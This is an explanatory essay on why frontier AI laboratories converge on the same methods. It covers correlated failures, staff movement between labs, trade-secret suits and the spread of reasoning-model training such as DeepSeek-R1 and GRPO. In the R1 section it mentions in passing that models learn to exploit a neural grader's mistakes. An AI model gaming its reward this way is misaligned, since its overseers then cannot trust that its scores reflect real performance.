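# Why frontier AI laboratories converge on the same methods, and whether they can stay independent

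## What would it mean for AI laboratories to be independent of one another?

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. The three best known are American. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google's DeepMind division makes Gemini. Meta and xAI also train large models in the United States, as do Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Baidu in China. These companies compete for customers and for the top of public rankings. They also hire from the same pool of researchers, read one another's papers, score their models on the same tests and rent similar chips from a few suppliers. Convergence happens when separate laboratories come to use the same inputs, methods or practices, or to build models that behave alike.

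Whether convergence matters depends on why one wants several laboratories. Competition is enough for a customer who wants lower prices. But if a customer or government wants one laboratory's system to catch what another's misses, the two systems must fail in different cases, and competition alone does not guarantee that.

The rivalry is close. In mid-November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog's compilation of company announcements. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in a Hindi daily, counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic,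 Google and Meta in the year up to 18 November. Releases this close together suggest that the companies are working at about the same level, but they don't prove copying, since a flagship model takes far longer than ten days to make.

### How a model is made

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that general-purpose models go through broadly the same stages no matter who builds them. Laboratories can become more alike at any of these stages.

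Developers begin by gathering enormous quantities of text, images and computer code, much of it from the internet, which they clean, label and convert into a form a model can learn from. They all draw on the same public internet, so some overlap in their data is hard to avoid. Developers must also choose an architecture, the layout of the model's neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing nodes, and training adjusts the strength of each connection between nodes, a number called a "weight". Most leading models now use the same architecture, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The transformer's distinguishing feature is an "attention" mechanism, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most for processing the rest, such as the words that determine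 a sentence's meaning.

In pre-training, the model takes in some of the data and predicts other parts of it. Each error slightly changes the weights, and after a very large number of changes the network holds a good deal of general knowledge and is called a "base model". Pre-training is often the stage that uses the most compute (the amount of calculation), according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

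Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Developers use curated feedback, specialised data sets and sometimes the outputs of another model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models with more data and compute in pre-training, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when a model is used. If so, two laboratories with nearly identical base models could still end up with rather different products. Post-training could also make their products similar even if their base models differ.

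Testing is the last stage before release, though developers test throughout. They run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models, and check for dangerous abilities. Test scores do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem the 2026 review calls the "evaluation gap". Developers then add a user interface and content filters, release the system and keep updating it.

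### Four kinds of sameness

People who complain that the laboratories are all the same may mean any of four things. Laboratories can share inputs (data, chips and staff), methods (the architecture and the training recipe), or organisational practices (such as safety policies, release procedures and job titles). Their models can also behave alike, including by failing on the same cases.

Any one of these can occur without the others. Suppose laboratories A and B each build a system that translates medical leaflets into English. If both license the same archive of leaflets, but A trains a transformer on it while B's linguists use it to write grammar rules by hand, they share an input and very little else. If both follow the same published training recipe, A on Finnish leaflets and B on Portuguese ones, they share a method but will mistranslate different words. If both have a safety board and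 require outside testers to approve each release, they are alike as organisations, however different their systems are. Even if A and B share none of this, both systems may mistranslate the same leaflet because its sentence about the dose is ambiguous.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. A customer can't tell from this shared practice whether the companies' models make the same mistakes. Equal test scores don't show this either. Two models that each score 90% may fail on the same tenth of the questions or on entirely different tenths. For many tasks, numerous models have the same accuracy but give conflicting predictions about individual people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews this phenomenon,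 known as the Rashomon effect.

### Independent failures

For someone who counts on several laboratories as backups for one another, shared failures are the kind of sameness that does the damage. Independence, in the sense that matters here, is the condition in which knowing that one laboratory's system fails on a case tells you nothing about whether another's fails on it. In symbols:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

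Suppose A's system and B's system now translate the same million leaflets, and each gets 1% of them wrong. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on 1% of 1% of the leaflets, or 100. A hospital that runs both and sends every disagreement to a human translator would miss at most those 100. If instead the systems fail on the same leaflets, both get the same 10,000 wrong, and the second system adds no protection.

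Most real pairs presumably lie somewhere between. When two systems have the same failure rate p, the correlation between their failures, written ρ, is the gap between the actual joint failure rate and p², divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

P(A and B fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Most people would call a correlation of 0.1 weak, but with p at 1% it raises the joint failures from 100 leaflets to 1,090, almost eleven times as many. When failures are rare, p² is so small that even a small ρ can add many more joint failures than p² accounts for. B's system is still a useful backup, since it correctly translates about 89 of every 100 leaflets on which A's fails. But anyone who multiplied the two failure rates together would plan for far too few bad leaflets. The same arithmetic applies to "defence-in-depth", which means layering several safeguards so that one catches what another misses.

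Independence is always relative to a set of cases. Two systems might fail independently on ordinary leaflets but together on leaflets written to confuse them. Systems can also differ more than independence requires. If two systems never fail on the same case, they are not independent, because a failure by one guarantees a success by the other, but they back each other up even better than independent systems would. Finally, a departure from the formula does not prove that one team copied another, because systems built by teams that never communicated can still fail on the same hard cases.

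Researchers understand the inner workings of models too poorly, for now, to compare them directly in most cases, so the practical way to test for independence is to run both systems on the same cases and count how often they fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) defines a measure called outcome homogenization, which is the observed rate at which all the systems fail together divided by a base rate. If the base rate is the joint failure rate expected of independent systems, a value of 1 means independence; the leaflet systems with a correlation of 0.1 would score about 10.9. Bommasani and colleagues hypothesized that decision-makers who build on the same training data or the same underlying model will tend to fail the same people. To their surprise, experiments with one vision model (CLIP) and one language model (RoBERTa) showed that building on a shared model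 did not always make joint failure worse. Both models are small and old by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's assistants, but it does show that shared failures can't be inferred from shared inputs alone.

Monoculture is the opposite extreme from independence, in which many nominally separate systems behave so alike that they fail together. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock like a disease. In the paper's model, many decision-makers who adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even when that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each of them alone. Each adopter acts sensibly and the loss appears only in the total, which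 is one reason not to expect laboratories or their customers to correct it unprompted.

### Why organisations in one field grow alike

Long before AI laboratories existed, sociologists were asking why separate organisations come to resemble one another. The standard account is *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983). DiMaggio and Powell studied fields, each consisting of the producers of similar goods or services and their main suppliers, customers and regulators. They argued that once a field has formed, "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them." They called this process institutional isomorphism and attributed it to three pressures.

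Coercive pressure comes from the organisations a firm depends on and from society's expectations. It may be formal, as with a law, or informal, as when a large customer buys only from suppliers with a certain kind of policy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers cannot tell what will work, they copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training bring the same idea of good work to whichever employer hires them.

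DiMaggio and Powell deliberately left out a fourth and more obvious cause, which is that competition punishes firms that use inferior methods. The two sociologists wanted to explain the similarity that competition leaves unexplained. If every AI laboratory uses the transformer because nothing else works as well, cutting the links between laboratories would change little, but if they use it because everyone else does, a more isolated laboratory might have found something different. Competition and imitation are difficult to tell apart because both usually lead laboratories to the same methods. Timing offers one clue, because competition favours a method once it has given somebody an advantage, whereas imitation can spread it before anyone has shown that it helps. Ordinary price competition is enough to explain some similarities, such as matching prices. Anthropic cut the price of its top model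 to $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which companies charge) and $40 per million output tokens on 9 November 2026, and eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same two prices, according to TecAdmin.

The theory has also drawn a serious objection from Beckert (2010). *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* accepts the three mechanisms, adds competition as a fourth, and argues that each can make organisations less alike as well as more alike. Colonial powers, for instance, used coercion to build institutions quite unlike those at home. Established institutions also direct resources to the people who sustain them, which makes the institutions hard to dislodge even under strong outside pressure. Most of Beckert's cases concern states, and he argues but does not demonstrate that the same logic holds for companies. The AI market does offer an example for competition.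 In the week that Anthropic took the top of the rankings, Meta went to the other end of the market with Muse Ember, a model for repetitive agent tasks priced at $0.10 per million input tokens. Predicting whether the mechanisms will make organisations more or less alike therefore requires knowing the conditions under which they operate.

Endacott and Leonardi later extended the theory in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*. They argue that organisations grow alike when they hand decisions to AI tools that learn from all users at once, because such tools favour whatever suits the average user. Their account concerns organisations that buy AI from a common vendor, so it applies less well to a laboratory that works mainly with its own models, unless different laboratories' models have become alike.

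DiMaggio and Powell's theory is about the forms and practices of organisations, so it applies fairly directly to laboratories' practices, plausibly to their methods, and only indirectly to whether two models fail on the same case. They expected organisations to become more similar where goals are vague and the technology uncertain, and AI developers often cannot tell whether a change to a training recipe will help until they have paid for the run. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a laboratory has good reason to start from something that has already worked elsewhere. Beckert notes more generally that copying a tested approach saves part of the cost of learning. DiMaggio and Powell also expected more similarity where organisations depend on the same concentrated sources of supply, as the laboratories do on a handful of chip makers and cloud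 companies, and where a profession trains the staff. AI researchers come out of the same doctoral programmes, publish at the same conferences and move from one laboratory to the next.

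## What do researchers carry with them when they change laboratories?

Researchers who leave for a rival could take source code, training data or the written recipe for an unreleased model, but much of what they carry is know-how. Training a large model takes many small decisions, such as how quickly to let the weights change or in what order to feed in the data, and people who have watched many runs learn which settings work without writing down the reasons. They also know which ideas failed. A failed run can use as much compute as a successful one, so a laboratory that hires someone who has seen the failure may avoid spending that compute itself.

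Researchers also bring taste, a sense of which problems deserve a year's work and which promising results won't hold up at larger scale. They know their former colleagues too, so they can tell a new employer who is good and who is unhappy, and can often persuade a few to follow.

American law restricts only part of what researchers carry with them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue over information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't have it. Code, data sets and logs of failed experiments can qualify, although it would be hard to prove that a former employee avoided a dead end because of a log. Nobody can own a person's general skill, taste or friendships. Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator whose remarks the law firm Beck Reed Riden reprinted, says that hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing its secrets,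 and that a company that sues must show that its rival received and used them. A non-compete clause goes further by barring an employee from working for rival firms for a fixed time, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce such clauses against employees.

### The moves of 2025 and 2026

Noam Shazeer and seven colleagues wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer. He left Google in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI, returned in 2024 under a licensing deal and then co-led Gemini's development. On 18 June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies* (2026). His new job is to lead OpenAI's research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.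 OpenAI could learn about the transformer from the 2017 paper without hiring him, but it could not read anywhere how Google builds Gemini or what the Gemini team tried and dropped.

A day after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him shortly afterwards. A month earlier, on 19 May, Andrej Karpathy had joined Anthropic's pre-training team, according to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology site. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, but he came to Anthropic from his own education start-up, so any inside knowledge he had of OpenAI's methods was presumably out of date.

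Thinking Machines Lab shows how quickly researchers can return to a laboratory they left. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict. By October one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had gone back to Meta. In January 2026 the company's chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, left for OpenAI, as did Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, and Fortune (2026) reported that Lia Guy, a researcher, was heading there the same week. Lilian Weng announced her departure later in the year. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within twelve months, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, which cites a report by The Information that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI systems to improve their successors. Zoph and Weng already knew how OpenAI worked, so the new knowledge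 they could offer was whatever Thinking Machines had learned in the meantime.

### How many people move?

Reporters write about these people because they are unusual, so their moves are little evidence of how often an ordinary researcher changes laboratory. Two companies have tried to measure that rate.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used public LinkedIn profiles covering 2023 and 2024 and found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire gave no counts, so 8 to 1 could mean 400 people against 50, or eight against one. It is also unclear whether the firm adjusted for company size, though it acknowledged that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team was always likely to lose more people. It left out xAI and DeepSeek as too new, and could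 not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta.

SignalFire also found that 80% of people hired at Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023 stayed for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Those who left did not necessarily join a rival. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to judge because both were still small and young.

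The later and more useful count comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that shared its analysis with Nolan. In August 2026 Zeki compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so 60% went to one of three direct competitors. Nolan does not report how many people left. Zeki's count also excludes managers and executives, so it may miss some of the people who make the news, such as Shazeer, who was a vice president at Google.

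Zeki's growth figures may matter more for convergence than its figures on departures. It found that research and engineering headcount had been growing by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, against 27% at DeepMind. A team that grows by 152% in a year is two and a half times as large at the end, so at least 60% of its members have been there for less than twelve months. At OpenAI's rate the share is at least 49%, and at DeepMind's 21%. These rates are averages, so individual years may have differed. Many of the newcomers arrive from universities or large technology companies rather than from a rival laboratory. Still, when half a team is new, about as many of its members learned their trade elsewhere as could teach them the laboratory's own methods.

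### California and Britain

*The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) gives the standard explanation for why Californian engineers move so freely between employers. Gilson attributed Silicon Valley's lead over the computer firms along Route 128, outside Boston, to an 1872 California statute that voids most non-compete agreements, which Massachusetts courts enforced. Others had credited a more open business culture. Trade-secret law was much the same in both places and, in his view, did little to stop unwritten knowledge from leaving with an employee. Each company would like to bind its own staff, but all of them benefit from being able to hire from one another, and the statute holds them to that arrangement.

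Later tests support the link between the law and mobility, though not in every industry. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used a national household survey to track how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. They moved more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Mobility was about as high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law matters and not just Silicon Valley's culture. The same law covers Californians outside the computer industry, but they changed jobs no more often than other Americans did, so the law seems to permit mobility but not to be enough to cause it.

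Michigan provided a cleaner test when it began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently because legislators repealed the old ban by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare inventors there, before and after the change, with inventors in states that still did not enforce the clauses. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers, especially those with narrow technical specialisms. Frontier researchers fit that description fairly well, so they would probably move less often if California enforced non-competes.

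English courts enforce non-competes if the terms are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its staff in Britain to such clauses for as long as a year, in some cases on full pay. Several AI companies release new flagship models within days of one another, so after a year, a researcher's knowledge of a particular training run, or of a rival's plans for its next model, will have lost much of its value. Taste and friendships will keep more of theirs, so the clause only delays their use at the next company. In California, companies have to rely on money. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI, for instance, has offered more stock than its competitors and let new employees take ownership of it sooner.

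### What the courts have decided

Without non-competes, a Californian company that believes a departing employee has taken its secrets must sue over trade secrets. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired away the engineers Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture and a senior finance executive to obtain xAI's secrets (Brittain, 2025, *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets*). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*).

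xAI then filed a narrower complaint about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI, it alleged, wanted to find out how xAI had developed its Grok 4 model because OpenAI's own updates were struggling to match Grok in reasoning and in reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding good outputs. Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* describes the judge's answer: recruiters routinely discuss a candidate's earlier work, and doing so does not by itself suggest an attempt to get at secrets. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good.

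Lin ruled on xAI's allegations, not on evidence of what OpenAI had learned, so information may still have passed between the companies. The ruling does make clear that an employer may ask a candidate about past work, and unwritten know-how can naturally travel through such conversations. Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had difficulty proving that OpenAI used a stolen secret, a problem raised in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A training trick may leave no visible mark on the finished model, and two teams can discover the same trick separately.

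Apple's suit against OpenAI has gone further, although it concerns consumer devices rather than AI models. Apple filed it on 10 July 2026 against OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. Apple alleges that one of them, Chang Liu, kept a company laptop and exploited a network vulnerability to download confidential files, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Counterclaims Against Apple In Hardware Secrets Case* (2026). The other, Tang Tan, is now OpenAI's hardware chief. Apple accuses him of asking job candidates who still worked at Apple to hold "show and tell" sessions, Semafor reported. OpenAI denies the claims.

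At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. On 27 November OpenAI filed its own claims, alleging that an engineer had sent its confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple denies obtaining information this way. Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026) notes that no court has yet found that either company stole anything.

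More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple has sued OpenAI and two of them. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of people from a competitor is legal in California, but that taking and using confidential documents would be a problem for OpenAI (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). So in practice, the law protects a company's files much better than it protects what former employees remember.

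### Does moving people make laboratories alike?

Researchers can move between laboratories without making the laboratories converge, even in what Axios describes as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem". A hire from laboratory A makes laboratory B more like A only if three conditions hold, and any of them can fail: the newcomer brings something B lacks, B adopts it, and A keeps using it.

When a firm gains knowledge from the people it hires, economists and management scholars call it "learning by hiring", and they usually study it through patents. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to pass to the new employer when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already did, when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology, and when the firm was less tied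 to its own past methods. A move between two laboratories that both train large transformers is close to the opposite case. If the finding applies here, each exchange of staff between two such laboratories should change them less than the one before, and hiring should most change a laboratory that is still doing something different.

In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2011) tested whether firms learn from the people they hire. They took patents that inventors had filed before changing jobs, matched each with a similar patent by someone else, and compared how often the hiring firm cited the two before and after the move. After the move, the firm's use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 219%, but almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own old ideas. Their colleagues did learn from them, though less than the total increase suggests, and the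 recruit remained important for years. Patents record inventions that a company chose to disclose, and a laboratory would never patent most of the settings and failed experiments that matter so much in training a model. Small lessons of that sort may spread faster or slower than patented ideas.

Some researchers leave because they want to work on something else. According to Verdict, Yann LeCun left Meta to build "world models", which simulate the physical world, after finding that he could not pursue them properly in a company focused on language models. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, also left to found his own company. Such departures make the field more varied but can make the old laboratory less so, because it loses someone who argued for another approach.

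DeepMind may be an example. Current and former staff told Nolan that it had reorganised around Gemini at the expense of open-ended science, and one former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory ended up building products for Google. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that the loss of researchers coincided with stricter rules on publication, including a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. The rules were meant to keep DeepMind's methods from competitors, but if Hurd is right that they helped drive researchers away, they also helped competitors hire people who knew those methods. The timing is his only evidence, however, and the staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned pay, morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public.

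DeepMind probably has more specialists in language and multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) than it did a year ago, although their share of its staff may be falling. In Zeki's figures, these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, which could suggest that DeepMind is moving away from its rivals, but the percentages are of different totals. DeepMind's most recent ratio is about two arrivals for every departure. At that ratio, if 100 people left, they would include 19 such specialists, and the 200 people who joined would include 31.

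Neither Zeki nor SignalFire recorded what any newcomer changed. That would require comparing a laboratory's methods before and after particular hires, and laboratories keep most of those methods secret. But a laboratory can catch up with its rivals without hiring from them. According to Fortune, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built models competitive with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without competing for the same staff. The two companies must have learned most of what they share with the American laboratories some other way, or worked it out themselves.

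## How fast do laboratories copy one another's advances?

A laboratory that can't hire its rivals' researchers can still read their papers, download their models and study their products. A full paper with code reveals the most, because another team can run the code and check the results. Google published the transformer this way in 2017.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its architecture, run it and train it further. The download doesn't include the training data, and nobody can work out from the weights alone which training settings the developer used or in what order. Most developers of open-weight models publish a report that provides some of this information, but they usually don't disclose the exact mix of data.

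Some reports describe results in detail but disclose little about methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave exam scores but omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety.

A product proves that something can be done, even if its developer doesn't explain how, and customers can probe it with questions. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares this to breaking the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, the others know it is possible and put serious effort into reproducing it.

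Talk between researchers is hard to place in this order. Over dinner, a researcher may reveal only a project's name or may answer the one question a rival team is stuck on, and the listener often can't tell whether what they heard is true.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. These were the first of what developers now call reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with about 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

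OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said the company had trained the chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning. Scores kept rising with more of this training, and also rose when the model spent longer on each question. OpenAI published example chains of thought for several hard problems. A rival therefore knew what kind of training to try, which two quantities to increase and roughly what the output should look like. OpenAI did not disclose how it rewarded the model, which problems it trained on, or how large the model was.

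OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on o1's reasoning.

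### What outsiders guessed

Academic teams began trying to rebuild o1 within weeks of its release. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) trained reward models (networks that grade a piece of reasoning) and built trees of alternative reasoning steps. It then joined steps from these trees into long chains of thought for a model to learn from.

In November the same project's next report, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), compared its work with five attempts by other teams, including Moonshot AI's k0Math and an early DeepSeek model called R1-Lite. The project also graded the attempts for openness, giving itself the full 79 points, k0Math 16, and Skywork O1, from the Chinese company Kunlun, zero. The grading is hardly impartial, but it suggests that some of the companies following OpenAI were secretive too.

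In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic guess in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, dividing the presumed method into four parts. The developer first teaches a model habits such as splitting up a problem and checking its own work, then designs a reward, which may grade individual steps as well as the final answer. The model then searches among many possible solutions and learns from what it finds. Zeng and colleagues gave search a central place partly because it had worked so well in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. OpenAI had not said that o1 searched in this way.

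### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. R1's recipe was simpler than the one Zeng and colleagues had proposed.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model it already had, without first training it on examples of worked reasoning. A program checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or whether code passed its tests, and gave some credit for using the required format. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the grader for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

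The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question 16 times. Each answer gets a reward r, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question about getting the answer right, so developers need problems the model can solve some of the time.

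Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work, often with the word "wait". Zeng and colleagues had noticed the same self-correction in o1's published examples. DeepSeek had not trained R1-Zero on demonstrations of this habit, so two laboratories can apparently get similar behaviour by rewarding correct answers. However, the web text used to train DeepSeek's base model may have included output from other companies' models.

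R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples at the start, a reward for staying in one language, supervised training on a wider range of tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. It published the weights and many of the training settings, so other laboratories could now build on a method that OpenAI had only outlined in September.

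R1 was roughly as good as o1 on some tests. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 scored 74.4%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 77.3%. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and that training o1 took ten times as many, but the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o.

### Did the method leak through people?

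Word of a reasoning project at OpenAI, known as Q*, had circulated since November 2023. There were also public hints. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, cites OpenAI's paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps and its hiring of Noam Brown, who had built poker-playing systems that plan ahead. The article adds that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more compute when they are used.

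Epoch AI reports, based on word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the advance within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had probably done much of the work beforehand, though it is impossible to tell whether that work came from rumours, published research or its own ideas. Anthropic did not release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025.

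Researchers arguing online disagree over what rivals learned from the release that they hadn't learned from the rumours. Some think rivals could rule out most of the wrong approaches from the few facts in OpenAI's announcement and from using the model. Another explanation is that rivals already had the idea but didn't know how well it worked, so they gave it few people and little compute until they saw o1's scores. The timing fits this second explanation fairly well, since no competing product appeared during ten months of rumours and several appeared within a few months of the release. But a laboratory might have been working quietly all along and released its model only in response to OpenAI's.

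DeepSeek, at least, did not much need a leak. Its researchers had published GRPO in 2024, before o1 came out, as a less compute-intensive version of an algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. They also had a strong base model. A tip that simple rewards were enough would still have saved them some experiments, but no public evidence shows whether they got one.

### The AlphaFold 2 precedent

Protein science is a cleaner test of how far a team can get from a rough outline, because both the original developers and the imitators eventually published. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 at CASP14, a protein-shape prediction contest. Within seven months, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it with RoseTTAFold, according to Epoch AI.

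The academics knew that AlphaFold 2 compared the sequences of related proteins, processed them with attention and produced a three-dimensional structure directly. They also knew that part of the network handled rotations of a molecule consistently. They did not know the detailed architecture, how DeepMind scored errors during training, or its other training innovations. DeepMind published these details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics' own paper came out.

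On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, which may explain some of the difference, but it suspects that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient design overall. The outline was enough to build a good system in seven months, but not one as good as DeepMind's.

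### The parts that everyone uses

Smaller improvements to the transformer have spread with much less drama. Four open-weight models released between December 2024 and August 2025 show how far this has gone: DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Their published designs have these parts in common:

- **Decoder-only transformer:** the network produces text one token at a time, using only the tokens that came before.
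- **Mixture of experts:** most layers contain many small sub-networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for any one token.
- **Rotary position embeddings:** the model keeps track of word order by rotating the numbers that represent a token through an angle that depends on its position.
- **RMSNorm:** a rescaling step keeps the numbers inside the network from growing or shrinking out of range.
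- **SwiGLU:** within each expert, one set of numbers controls how much of another set passes through.

Laboratories could read about RMSNorm, rotary embeddings and SwiGLU in public papers. RMSNorm came from academic researchers, rotary embeddings came from a small Chinese company, and Noam Shazeer proposed SwiGLU in 2020 while he was at Google. He did not explain why SwiGLU worked and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Other developers adopted it because it did slightly better in tests, so competition may explain its spread as well as imitation does.

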